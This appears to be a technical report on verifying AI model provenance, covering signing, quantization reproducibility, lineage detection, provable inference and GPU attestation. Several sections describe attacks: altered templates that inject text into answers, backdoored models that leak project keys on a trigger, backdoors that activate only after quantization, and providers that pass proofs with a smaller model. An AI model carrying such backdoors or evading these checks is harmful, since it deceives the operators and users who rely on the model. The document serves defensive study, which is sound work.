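A signature is useful only if someone checks it, and organisations that run models at scale use software to download them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery* examines KServe, a widely used program for running models on clusters of servers. Each time KServe starts a copy of a model from ordinary online storage, a helper program downloads the files and passes them to the software that answers requests. By default, the helper does not check signatures. An add-on from Red Hat can check them, but an administrator has to install it and mark the workloads it should cover.

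A KServe contributor, who wrote the paper, has proposed building the check into the helper program. An administrator would specify an expected digest, an expected signer, or both. In "enforce" mode, the model would not start if any part of the check failed. A missing signature would count as a failure, because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. In "warn" mode, the model would start anyway and the system would record a warning. The paper describes this mode as a temporary step for organisations with many unsigned models, and one that provides no security. The proposal was still under review in July 2026.

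Checking only that a model has the expected signer is not enough. As with a pinned key, an attacker who controls the storage can restore an old, flawed version. The attacker can also substitute a different model that Larkfield signed, perhaps one meant for testing. The proposal would therefore let administrators specify the model's name and version as well as its signer. It leaves open how to ensure that a version is recent.

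The time it takes to hash large files is a common worry. The paper measured downloads of 14 and 140 gigabytes from storage on the same machine, the larger of which took 37 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1%, because the processor could hash faster than the disk could deliver. Hashing the files afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the computer had to read everything from disk again. These figures exclude the time needed to check the certificate and signature, which the paper did not measure but which does not grow with the size of the model.

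Checking at download also doesn't fully establish premise 4, that the thing in use is the thing that was signed. Other programs in the same group may be able to change the verified files on disk. If only the software that answers requests restarts, KServe reuses those files without running the helper program again.

### Files outside the signature

A publisher who signs only the weights leaves other files open to change. These include the template, which wraps each user's question in extra text before the model receives it, and any accompanying code, which may edit the answer before the user reads it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* tested whether someone could use these files to change a system's answers without changing the model itself.

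The researchers tested fifteen open and closed models, including some that interpret images, and used five of them in the main comparison of defences. They made harmless changes, such as inserting a visible banner into the answer, and measured how often the change reached the user. Without defences, it reached the user in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. With signatures on the weights and packages but not on the templates and settings, the rate was 75% to 82%. With tools that scanned the text files for suspicious content, it was a similar 71% to 80%.

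The drop in successes under partial signing is not good evidence that partial signing helps. There is no reason to expect fewer successes when the signature leaves out the altered files, and the paper attributes rates below 100% to the way programs display, parse and filter answers. The models' scores moved by less than two percentage points on six of the seven sets of test questions, so a hospital that tested only accuracy would probably notice nothing. On the seventh, image captions, the score fell by about 11 points but recovered fully once the researchers removed the inserted text.

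A signature over the complete set of files blocks the attack, because any altered file has a different digest. This follows from how signatures work and is not an experimental result. OMS makes such a signature easy to produce, since Larkfield can list every file in one manifest. The hospital then has to check every file that it loads and refuse any that the manifest does not list. It also has to check that the signature comes from the signer it expects, because the attacker in this study, who takes a genuine model, changes the surrounding files and uploads the set again, could sign the complete set under a new name.

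Larkfield's signature does not cover templates that the hospital's staff write, so the hospital would have to sign those itself. Many people also run a compressed copy of a model, which the developer's signature does not cover, as Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*.

### Signing which registry delivered a file

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a model, names it hospital/notes and keeps it on an internal registry. Its download tool also searches a public hub. An attacker uploads a file with the same name and a higher version number to the public hub, so the tool picks it as the newest. Security engineers call this dependency confusion. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* recounts that in 2021 the researcher Birsan reported using it successfully against Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and more than 30 other organisations.

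The usual defence is a settings file that tells the tool where to look for each name. If someone mistypes a line or another program overrides it, the attack succeeds silently, and nothing in the downloaded file reveals where it came from. The paper proposes a second signature:

1. The publisher signs the package.
2. The registry checks the package on arrival and countersigns it with its own key.
3. The hospital lists which registry may supply which names, and pins the fingerprint of each registry's key.
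4. The hospital's tool rejects a package if either signature is missing or the countersignature comes from the wrong registry.

The paper compared eight existing systems for distributing software, including npm, PyPI, NuGet and Docker. It found none that did all four of these things: require publishers to sign, give each registry a key, require countersignatures, and make the user's tool enforce all of this. NuGet comes fairly close, but its countersignatures are optional and its installer does not require them by default. The paper compared the systems' features, not how often attacks on them succeed, and none of the eight is a model hub.

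This design would protect hospital/notes well. The hospital runs the internal registry, so its staff can read the fingerprint off the server instead of trusting a first download. For a public hub, the registry publishes its key at a fixed web address, and a newcomer who pins that key is again accepting it at first contact.

A countersignature also doesn't protect users when a name passes to a new owner. If an attacker registers the abandoned name Larkfield, the hub will countersign the attacker's upload in good faith. The hospital would notice only if it had already pinned the original Larkfield's key. The paper explicitly excludes imitated names and assumes that attackers have not stolen a publisher's or registry's private key.

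### Checking a model every time it loads

Hashing during the download adds little overhead, but it happens only once. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) argue that users should check a model before every use, because insiders can change files that have already passed a check. They cite an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance.

Ordinary hashing makes frequent checks slow. A function such as SHA-256 works through a file from beginning to end, with each step depending on the one before. Gan and Ghodsi report that GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor. If each parameter takes four bytes, the model is 6.4 gigabytes. At the same rate, a 140-gigabyte model would take about nine and a half minutes to hash each time it loaded.

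Sentry moves the hashing to the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model. It splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at the same time, and combines the results in a Merkle tree, the structure that public logs use. It hashes the weights after they reach the GPU's memory, so it detects changes made on disk after the download. In its best arrangement, Sentry computed digests between 11 and 269 times faster than the ordinary processor (CPU). The largest gains came with hash functions that CPUs compute slowly. For SHA-256, which modern CPUs have special circuits to speed up, the gain ranged from 1.1 to 30 times across all of Sentry's arrangements.

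The test models were small by current standards. GPT2-XL fits easily in the 48 gigabytes of memory on the GPU that Gan and Ghodsi used, whereas a model of several hundred gigabytes has to be split across several chips. The method should suit such models, since each chip can hash its own share, but Gan and Ghodsi did not measure its speed at that size.

Sentry strengthens premise 4 considerably but assumes premise 2. Gan and Ghodsi assume that a secure system links keys to developers and that the hospital's own checking software is sound. Sentry's digest for a model covers its weights, so the hospital would still need a signed manifest for the templates and settings.

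### Signing while few people check

Supporters of signing can concede most of these weaknesses. Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that attackers have already exploited the supply chain for open models, and that Sigstore would let publishers sign their models and prove properties of the training data. A signature takes little effort to make, and nobody can enforce a signature check on unsigned models. If investigators later find that a thief used Larkfield's account in March, its customers can use the signatures to identify the affected files.

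As with changed SSH keys, a few careful users may protect the rest. If a mirror serves everyone the same altered model, anyone who checks it against Larkfield's correct account will see the check fail and can warn the others. This does not work for an impostor's page, because every user may copy the impostor's name from it and see the check pass.

The objection to signing under these conditions is that people will read too much into a label. Suppose 2% of the pages that appear to offer models from well-known developers belong to impostors, and 60% of the genuine pages are signed, while every impostor signs because it takes only a few minutes. Of every 1,000 pages, 588 are then genuine and signed, and 20 are false and signed. A hospital that picks a page labeled "signed" has a 20 in 608 chance, or 3.3%, of picking a false one, compared with 2% if it ignores the label. These percentages are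 invented, but the label raises the risk whenever impostors sign more often than genuine publishers do.

Tools that are hard to use make the problem worse. Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Longitudinal Study of Usability in Identity-Based Software Signing* that poor usability can lead people to misconfigure the check or skip it. Hubs have responded by checking signatures for the user, which Sigstore presents as a reasonable choice for users who trust the hub. But a hospital that relies on the hub's check loses protection against a compromised hub, which was a main reason for signing.

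The objection is to the label rather than the signature. A publisher loses nothing by signing, and a hospital that knows the right account can use the signature to rule out an impostor. Hubs could remove much of the danger by displaying "signed by release@larkfield-ai.example" instead of "signed", and by never reassigning abandoned account names. Download tools could avoid taking the expected signer from the page that supplied the model.

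## When the model that runs is not the model that was signed

Suppose the hospital gets Larkfield's account name from a contract, downloads the model and verifies every file against the signed manifest. But the model needs more memory than the hospital's chips have, so a technician downloads a compressed copy that a volunteer has published. Larkfield never signed that copy, so premise 4, that the thing in use is the thing that was signed, has failed without any attack.

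Fine-tuning and merging have the same effect. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* points out that data suppliers, the original developer, fine-tuners and operators may all have contributed to the model that runs. One signature cannot record what each of them did, so the hospital needs other evidence to connect the derived model to the signed one.

### How quantization changes a file

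Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. Developers often publish weights as 16-bit numbers. A common four-bit format divides the weights into small blocks and stores a whole-number code for each weight and a scale for each block. The software that runs the model multiplies each code by its block's scale to approximate the original weight. If the scale is 0.02, a weight of 0.147 becomes code 7, which the software reads back as 0.14. At four bits per weight, a 140-gigabyte model shrinks to 35 gigabytes plus the scales. The compression program searches for the scale that gives each block the smallest error. It can give some weights more importance than others, using a calibration file made by running the model over sample text.

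Many people download compressed models in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. A third party usually does the compression, rather than the model's developer.

### Whether an outsider can repeat the compression

If compression always gave the same result, the hospital could compress Larkfield's signed model itself and compare the result's digest with that of the volunteer's file. Software projects already do something similar. Testers for the Debian operating system rebuild its packages from source under varied conditions and get identical files for over 96% of them.

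Liu and Tsai measured how far this is possible for compressed models. They treat the compressed file Q as the output of a transformation T with five inputs:

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

- W is the full-precision weights.
- θ is the recipe, which sets the precision of each part of the model.
- C is the calibration file.
- M is the tokenizer, the templates and the metadata.
- E is the environment: the version of the compression program, the compiler and settings that its builder used, and the type of processor.

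A file Q is independently verifiable if someone else, given only the inputs the publisher disclosed, can compute a file Q′ with H(Q′) = H(Q). The Independent Verifiability Rate is the share of files that are independently verifiable.

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no GGUF weights. The other 198 came from 61 publishers, and Liu and Tsai checked one representative file from each repository for a record of every input. None of the 198 files had a complete record.

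Files that failed this test may still be reproducible. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so a file could pass that part of the test only if its publisher had described the environment elsewhere. In 19 repositories the publisher named the llama.cpp release on the model card, the page that describes the model, but no card identified the compiler or the processor. Of the 198 files, 148 lacked only a record of the environment. That count is generous because it treats the parent weights of fine-tuned models as available. A verifier without a record of the environment can also try several and see whether one gives a match. At least three of the 198 files would pass that way, and nobody has measured the rate for the rest.

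### The settings that were missing

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four of these repositories, a four-bit and an eight-bit version of each of four of Alibaba's Qwen models. The repositories all belonged to one publisher, who had disclosed the weights, the calibration file and the llama.cpp release. They ran the rebuild on x86 and Arm, the two main processor families, and compared the weights but not the metadata, which includes file paths from the publisher's computer.

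| What the rebuild used | Matches on x86 | Matches on Arm |
|---|---|---|
| Information on the model card | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| The card and the recipe | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| The card, the recipe and the right rounding setting | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The recipe was missing because "four-bit" on a model card is only a rough description. The publisher had kept some parts of the model at higher precision than the program's standard recipe does. The file's header lists these choices, so a verifier can copy them.

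The rounding setting determines how the program computes a × b + c. Some builds round once, after the addition, and others also round after the multiplication. Suppose a computer keeps two digits and calculates 1.2 × 1.2 + 0.42. If it rounds once, it gets 1.86 and rounds that to 1.9. If it rounds twice, it first rounds 1.44 to 1.4, then adds 0.42 and rounds 1.82 to 1.8. A difference this small can make the program choose a different scale for a block, which changes the stored codes. The setting mattered only on Arm because the Arm builds rounded once by default, while the x86 builds rounded twice.

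Two of the three remaining failures on Arm were trivial, since the files differed only in how they stored blocks of zeros. The third file failed on both processors. Its publisher had used an older release of llama.cpp that adapts itself to the exact processor it is built on, and none of the six configurations Liu and Tsai tried gave a match.

They could not recreate the calibration file either. From the same sample text, they got values that typically differed from the published ones by about one part in 18,000. Compressing a model with their file instead of the publisher's changed 141 of its 335 tensors, the blocks of numbers that make up a model. A publisher therefore has to supply the calibration file itself, not just a description of how it was made.

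Seven out of eight is encouraging but is weak evidence about GGUF files in general, because the trial covered a single publisher who had disclosed an unusual amount. Liu and Tsai repeated the trial on two of the same publisher's files for a model from IBM's Granite family, and once they had the recipe, both files matched. Fixing the rounding for everyone would also have little effect on accuracy. On the one model they tested, the setting that makes processors produce the same result worsened the standard measure of prediction error by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance. The change was still an open proposal for llama.cpp in September 2026.

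### When the match is only approximate

A verifier who cannot find the right environment could rebuild the file in another one and check whether the differences look like tampering. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, a change in the rounding setting altered 0.22% of the four-bit weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. An attacker who changes a stored code must move it by at least one step, which typically shifts the weight by 0.27 standard deviations, about 20 times as far. Counting the weights that moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations should therefore expose large-scale tampering.

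The detection floor is the smallest amount of tampering that a verifier can reliably distinguish from honest variation using such a count. Liu and Tsai put it at 0.02% of the weights for a verifier who knows which two environments to compare, and at about 0.2% for one who must allow for all five pairs of environments in their calibration. At the higher floor, an attacker could alter about two million of the model's roughly 1.1 billion weights in the four-bit format and stay within the range of honest differences.

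Even that figure assumes the attacker picks weights at random. In a separate test, Liu and Tsai made tiny edits to the row of weights that represents a single word, each too small to count as a change. In two out of three attempts, the edits changed the model's answer. For example, the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The statistical check missed these edits, but an exact comparison of digests would have caught them.

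Rebuilding only a random sample of the file does not solve the problem either. If an attacker has altered m of N blocks and the verifier rebuilds k of them, the chance of catching at least one altered block is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k).

The 1.1 billion weights form about 4.3 million blocks of 256. If the attacker alters ten blocks and the verifier rebuilds 1% of all blocks, the chance of detection is roughly 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 10%. To reach 90%, the verifier would have to rebuild about a fifth of the file, and that share grows toward the whole file as the attacker alters fewer blocks.

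### What the compressor's signature proves

The volunteer who compressed Larkfield's model could sign the result. If the hospital knows the volunteer's key, it can then verify that the file came from the volunteer and has not changed since. But the signature covers only H(Q), so it does not show that Q was made from Larkfield's weights. A dishonest volunteer could insert a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) during compression and sign the file, and the check would succeed. Larkfield's signature on the original would also still be valid, so checking both signatures would not reveal the change.

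Liu and Tsai propose that the compressor sign a statement listing all the inputs: the digest of the original weights, the recipe, the calibration file, the environment and the non-weight files. Anyone could then repeat the compression and test the claim. Independent rebuilders could publish signed reports of a match or mismatch in a public log, which the hospital could consult instead of repeating the compression itself.

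| What the hospital has | What it can conclude about the compressed file |
|---|---|
| Larkfield's signature on the original | Nothing |
| The compressor's signature on the file | Who published it |
| The compressor's signed statement of inputs | What the compressor claims to have done |
| The statement and a matching rebuild by someone it trusts | That the compression followed the statement |

The last row still leaves two gaps. First, GGUF compressors usually start by converting the developer's files to another 16-bit format, so the digest in the statement may belong to the converted copy, which Larkfield never signed. A rebuilder would have to repeat the conversion too. Liu and Tsai tried this for one repository and got an exact match. Second, a matching rebuild confirms which calibration file the compressor used but not that the file is harmless.

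The hospital can avoid most of this by downloading Larkfield's signed model and compressing it on its own computer. Or Larkfield could publish compressed versions and list them in its signed manifest, so that checking premise 4 would again require only comparing digests. Neither option helps with the many compressed models that other people have already published.

### Recognising a relative by its weights

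Fine-tuning is harder to repeat than compression because training involves random steps and depends on the hardware. But it usually leaves most of a model's structure in place, so an investigator can look for similarities that suggest two models are related, without needing a signature from anybody.

The network equipment company Cisco has published a free tool for this, the Model Provenance Kit. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, the tool first compares the two models' architectures, meaning the number, type and size of their layers. If these are identical, it classifies the models as related. Otherwise it compares the weights in five ways and combines the results into a score between 0 and 1. For example, it compares how the numbers representing different words relate to one another, a pattern that differs between training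 runs and survives fine-tuning.

The most direct of the five measures is the cosine similarity of corresponding weights. For two lists of weights u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

Identical lists score 1. If fine-tuning adds random changes 5% as large as the weights, the score falls only to about 0.999. Two unrelated lists of n numbers that average zero typically score within about 1/√n of zero, or 0.001 for a million weights. Unrelated models are therefore very unlikely to score high by chance, provided the tool can match up their layers.

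Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models and counted a score of at least 0.70 as a match. It reported 96.4% accuracy, 98.1% precision (the share of reported matches that were real) and 94.6% recall (the share of real relatives that the kit found). These percentages correspond to the following counts:

| | Kit reports a match | Kit reports no match |
|---|---|---|
| 55 related pairs | 52 | 3 |
| 56 unrelated pairs | 1 | 55 |

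The kit recognised all the ordinary fine-tuned and quantized models. Cisco attributes the four errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers with half the width. That explains missed relatives better than it explains a false match. One false match in 56 is too few to establish a reliable rate, but the rate could matter when someone uses the kit to search Cisco's database of about 150 base models. At one error in 56, a model unrelated to any of them would produce two or three false matches on average. The rate in ordinary use may be lower, because the benchmark deliberately included difficult pairs.

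The rule about identical architectures should be treated with caution because a developer can train a new model from scratch using someone else's published design. Cisco's test included independent reproductions, and the kit correctly separated open_llama from Meta's Llama 2. Help Net Security lists several other kinds of difficult pair in the benchmark, but none in which someone had deliberately disguised a copy. The error rates may therefore understate how often the kit would fail when a developer is trying to evade a licence.

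A match is good evidence that two models share an ancestor. That can settle a dispute about licences or help a hospital identify which security warnings to follow. It doesn't reveal which model came first, who changed it or what the changes do. A copy of Larkfield's model with a small backdoor would correctly score as a close relative. The test also needs a reference copy, and if the hospital uses weights from the Larkfield-AI page, a match links the suspicious model to the impostor. The hospital should instead use weights whose signature it has checked against Larkfield's key, or rely on Cisco to have put the right models in its database.

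### Models behind a service

Many users never receive a model file. They send a prompt to a company's servers and get a reply, so they have nothing to hash or compare. The company could switch to a cheaper model during busy hours, and the reply would still read well.

In early November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) credits Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and collaborators at the universities EPFL and MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. FlashProve uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. Suppose Larkfield offered a model this way:

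1. Larkfield computes a commitment, Com(W), from the model's weights W and publishes it as the model's fingerprint. It cannot later substitute other weights, and nobody can work out W from the commitment.
2. The hospital sends a prompt x and receives a reply y.
3. Larkfield computes a proof π that weights matching the fingerprint turn x into y.
4. The hospital runs Verify(A, x, y, Com(W), π), where A is the model's publicly known architecture. The program accepts or rejects the proof.

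If someone at the data centre had used different weights or edited the reply, Larkfield could not produce a valid proof.

Anthropic tested the system on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token (a unit of text, often part of a word). Preparing the commitment took 39 minutes, and it covered about 16 million requests. The user downloads the 6.5-megabyte commitment once, then a proof of nearly 19 megabytes for each request of 1,024 tokens. Checking each proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. A hospital that checked 1,000 such requests a day would download 19 gigabytes of proofs and spend almost five hours checking them on those threads. For the provider, generating proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as processing the same text with vLLM, a common program for serving models, and about 94 times as much at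 the heaviest load.

The proofs also cover a narrower case than a normal chat service. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's technical report, gives a limit of 1,024 tokens of context. The model must be a "mixture of experts", which uses only part of its network for each token. The proof applies to a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and always picks its reply in the same way, whereas ordinary services use rounded decimals and some randomness. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that Anthropic compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version's top choices, and none matched in full. A provider would have to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser test, which gives less assurance.

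FlashProve is a research result that a hospital cannot yet ask for. Its designers verified the protocol's security with Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, but that verification does not cover the fast checking program that people would run. The two programs agreed on every test proof. Anthropic's code repository describes the release as unmaintained, and Mint's *What is FlashProve?* found no announced plan to use it in Anthropic's products or anyone else's.

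### Who vouches for the model's fingerprint

A valid proof connects a reply to a fingerprint, but someone still has to connect the fingerprint to a model. In *Hollow-LLM Attack*, Gong, Liu and Li (2026) show how a provider could abuse this if it is the only source for that second connection. They studied earlier systems that also had a public architecture and secret weights. A dishonest provider could announce a large model but fill it with a small one, choosing the remaining weights so that the extra layers pass their input through unchanged. The provider then runs and pays for only the small model, yet every proof is valid because the padded model would give the same replies. Gong and colleagues do not consider this a flaw in the cryptography, because the proof establishes that the reply is consistent with the committed weights. Users had assumed that it also established the model's size.

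If a model's weights are published, outsiders could check the fingerprint by recomputing the commitment from a signed copy, as long as the provider discloses any random values it used. Anthropic's test used a third party's four-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick, so a check against Meta's original weights would first have to account for the compression. If the weights are secret, the hospital has to rely on the word of the developer, Larkfield. Larkfield would sign the fingerprint and the hospital would check the signature with Larkfield's key, so the check again depends on premise 2.

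An outside evaluator can also help users confirm that they are using a model it has tested. Suppose a testing laboratory examines Larkfield's service, checks the proof that comes with each reply and publishes the model's fingerprint beside its results. A hospital that later sees the same fingerprint knows it is using the model the laboratory tested, whatever that model's size or history. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, reports that participants considered proving which version is running technically feasible and useful for this purpose. The laboratory is in effect pinning the model, so a new version would need a new test.

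Some alternatives take less computation but require trust in someone else. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that a receipt signed by the provider comes from the party under suspicion, and that methods which compare a model's internal values require the checker to have the weights. Attestation by the chip requires trust in the chip maker instead.

Song's own design keeps the cryptographic approach but proves the ordinary decimal calculation that providers already run. The provider commits to a record of the whole calculation, then proves only randomly chosen parts. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong, k samples catch the error with probability 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. A cheating provider could retry in private until the samples miss the error, so Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. With σ = 0.5 and 105 samples, the chance that at least one succeeds is at most 2⁶⁴ × 0.5¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, or less than one in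 two trillion. However, this guarantee does not cover a provider that skips slightly less than half the work. Lowering σ to 0.1 would extend it to providers that skip as little as a tenth, but would require 691 samples.

Song, an independent researcher, tested proofs of complete replies on models far smaller than Maverick. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, proving a reply with a somewhat weaker guarantee took about 103 times as long as producing it. Song therefore suggests proving about 1% of replies, chosen at random after the provider has committed to all of them. This could deter routine cheating, but about 99% of replies would reach the hospital without a proof.

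### Backdoors behind valid signatures

All of these methods concern where a model came from. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes how the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the model ran inside a programming assistant and encountered its trigger, it leaked the project's passwords and keys. The researchers concluded that almost none of the tools companies run today would detect this. In a separate experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

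ProjectDiscovery could have put a valid signature on its copy, but a hospital that expected Alibaba's signature would still have rejected the model. If an insider at Alibaba had added the same backdoor before the company signed the model, the hospital would have accepted it.

An attack that Liu and Tsai cite would pass still more checks. The developer prepares a full-precision model that behaves normally and turns malicious only after quantization. The developer's signature is valid, the compressor is honest, and an independent re-derivation matches exactly, because the compression produces what the developer planned. Liu and Tsai briefly tried the attack on a small model and did not get it to work, so it may be harder than it sounds, but re-derivation cannot rule it out.

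Companies can also test the model's behaviour, but tests can easily miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. If one prompt in a million sets off the backdoor, 10,000 random test prompts have about a 1% chance of including one. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior" in joint guidance on open-weight models, reported by Help Net Security. They argue that no amount of testing can establish what a file is, only how it behaves. They recommend that companies use signatures to confirm that they have the file its developer published, and record the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk.

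The order matters because test results apply only to the version tested. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compression can weaken a model's built-in protections without changing its performance on ordinary tasks. If the hospital tests Larkfield's original and then runs the compressed copy, it may be relying on safeguards that no longer work. It should first decide which file it will run and establish where that file came from, then test that file and pin its hash.

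## Giving a chip an identity at the factory and passing it on

The hospital can hash every model file before running it, but it cannot hash the eight chips in its server, because nobody can read out their transistors as a file. It can only test whether a chip holds a particular private key, called the device identity key. Each chip has its own, and the maker certifies the matching public key at the factory. So for chips, premise 2 (that the first key belongs to the expected party) depends on what happened on a production line months before the hospital placed its order.

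### Enrolment on the production line

Makers differ in the details, but enrolment typically has four steps:

1. The chip acquires a secret. Either a machine writes one into it or the chip produces its own.
2. A test station records the chip's public key and serial number.
3. The maker's certificate authority signs a certificate that links the public key to the serial number and model.
4. The station stores the certificate in the chip or a database, then permanently disables the circuits that could read or overwrite the secret.

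The chip is in the station's socket, which establishes which chip the station is communicating with. Stajano and Anderson's doctor relied on the same kind of physical contact when she touched her computer to the thermometer. A factory is therefore a good place for a first contact, as long as the people and machines there can be trusted.

Suppose a contractor packages 10,000 chips but asks the maker for 10,100 certificates. The extra 100 are for key pairs on a laptop, where a program can use them to pass as 100 genuine chips. The maker can catch this by comparing the number of certificates with the number of chips delivered. If the contractor claims the other 100 chips were scrapped, the maker will notice only if it also collects the scrap.

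### Who could copy the secret

| Source of the secret | Who could copy it | What the factory must do |
|---|---|---|
| A machine injects it | Anyone who controls the machine that generates it, the link to the chip, or a backup | Erase every copy outside the chip |
| The chip generates it | Someone who can break into the chip or predict its random numbers | Build a sound random number generator and certify only keys that came from chips |
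| The chip derives it from physical variation | Someone who can measure the variation, or read the key while the chip is using it | Measure each chip once without keeping the result |

Injecting keys is quick, and the maker can create them outside the chip with a well-tested generator. But a forgotten backup could expose every chip whose key it contains, including those already sold, and no test on a finished chip would reveal that a copy of its key exists.

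A key that the chip generates never has to leave it, so an honest factory has no copy that could leak. The key's security then depends heavily on the chip's random number generator. If a faulty design could produce only 2³² different secrets (about 4.3 billion), an attacker could try them all. 100,000 such chips would form about five billion pairs, so on average roughly one pair would share a key.

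Engineers call the last type a physically unclonable function. One version uses memory cells that settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. Tiny manufacturing differences determine which value each cell tends to take, so every chip has its own pattern. The pattern varies slightly each time. If each of 256 cells has a 5% chance of flipping, the chance of an exact repeat is 0.95²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 500,000. The factory therefore stores correction data that lets the chip recover the same key each time. A thief who opens a switched-off chip finds no stored key. The name overstates the protection, though, because a dishonest factory that measures the pattern during enrolment can calculate the key too.

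All three methods still need the certificate. Without one, the hospital knows only that some device holds some key.

### The keys inside an H100

NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a mode called confidential computing, which is meant to protect data from whoever operates the server. NVIDIA has published only part of the design. Researchers at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed more of it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026). They modified the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver software to record its exchanges with the chip, then compared these records with NVIDIA's patents, talks and papers. Some details remain uncertain. For example, NVIDIA assigned attestation to one processor inside the chip in a talk and to a different one in its patents.

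According to this reconstruction, each chip has a device identity key burned into fuses during manufacturing. Fuses are tiny links that a machine can change once and never restore. This is compatible with either injection or generation on the chip. At start-up, the chip combines its fused secret s with m, the digests of certain firmware (the chip's built-in software), to derive a second key pair:

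attestation key = F(s, m)

If the firmware changes, m changes, and so does the attestation key. The chip signs a certificate for the new key with its device identity key, and from then on it signs reports with the attestation key. The checker therefore has to follow a chain of five certificates:

| Certificate | Signed with | Where the checker gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Its own key | A copy stored with the checking program |
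| Model | The root key | The driver |
| Provisioner | The model key | The driver |
| Device identity | The provisioner's key | The chip |
| Attestation | The device identity key | The chip |

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the checking program replaces it with its own copy. Otherwise an attacker who had taken over the driver could supply a false root with a complete chain beneath it. The hospital's trust anchor is therefore a file that came with the checking program, and anyone who supplied an altered program could choose the anchor.

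A valid certificate chain identifies the chip that sent the response. To check whether the chip's firmware is the version NVIDIA intended, the hospital needs reference measurements, which are signed lists of the digests that each firmware and driver version should produce. NVIDIA publishes these lists, which have their own certificate chain.

### One check from challenge to verdict

Suppose the hospital wants to check one of its eight chips before sending it patient notes. The checking program runs inside a confidential virtual machine, a part of the server whose memory the main processor encrypts.

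1. The program picks a fresh random number N, called a nonce, and asks the chip for a report that includes it.
2. It collects the certificates, puts in its own root, and checks each signature. It also asks an NVIDIA server whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them.
3. The chip returns a report with N, up to 64 measurements, and the versions of its firmware and driver. It signs the report with its attestation key.
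4. The program checks this signature with the public key in the attestation certificate, and checks that N is the number it sent. An old recording would contain a different number.
5. It downloads the reference measurements for the reported versions and checks NVIDIA's signature on them.
6. It compares each measurement with the allowed values. A single mismatch means that the chip fails.

According to NVIDIA, after a successful check, the user or the control software must still set the chip to "ready" before it will accept work in this mode. If an administrator's script sets the chip to "ready" regardless of the result, the check provides no protection.

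Intel (2026) shows a sample verdict for two newer NVIDIA chips, with separate results for the nonce, the report's signature, the certificates and the reference measurements, and a single overall result that software can act on. The chips' own certificates expire at the end of the year 9999, while the certificates for the reference measurements expire in late 2027. It is hard to return a chip to the factory for a new certificate, but NVIDIA can sign a new list of measurements at any time.

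Intel offers the check as a service. It verifies its own processor but normally forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and passes back the answer, so it usually doesn't provide a second opinion on the GPU. Customers can run the GPU check locally instead, but it still gets the reference measurements and revocation status from NVIDIA. Either way, the hospital relies on NVIDIA to have certified the right key, published the right measurements and revoked any bad certificates.

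A correct verdict also does not rule out design flaws. On a working H100, Gu and colleagues found that some information about the commands sent to the chip was unencrypted. Someone controlling the server could read this information and change it in ways that might repeat, skip or reorder commands. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

### What the general standards add

NVIDIA's chain is specific to its own products. Several standards cover parts of the same job for devices from any maker.

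IEEE 802.1AR standardises device certificates, distinguishing the initial certificate that the maker installs from a local one that the owner adds later. The hospital could use the initial certificate once to identify a new server, then issue a local one that names it "radiology server 3". The initial certificate should never expire, but Pritikin, Richardson and colleagues report in *Bootstrapping Remote Secure Key Infrastructure (BRSKI)* that some makers limit it to three years or less. Each maker can also have its own root, so the hospital still has to find the right one.

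A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip in most business computers. Its maker gives it an endorsement key and usually a certificate for that key. The endorsement key normally only decrypts, and the TPM makes separate attestation keys for signing, because anyone who collected reports all signed with the endorsement key could track the computer. To certify an attestation key, an authority encrypts a secret so that the TPM will release it only if it holds both that key and the endorsement key. If the TPM returns the secret, the authority signs a certificate for the attestation key.

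The TPM also keeps a running digest of the software that the computer loads. For each new program with digest m, it computes

R_new = H(R_old ‖ m),

where ‖ means "followed by". Malicious software that loads late cannot erase its predecessors from R, or itself, without restarting the computer.

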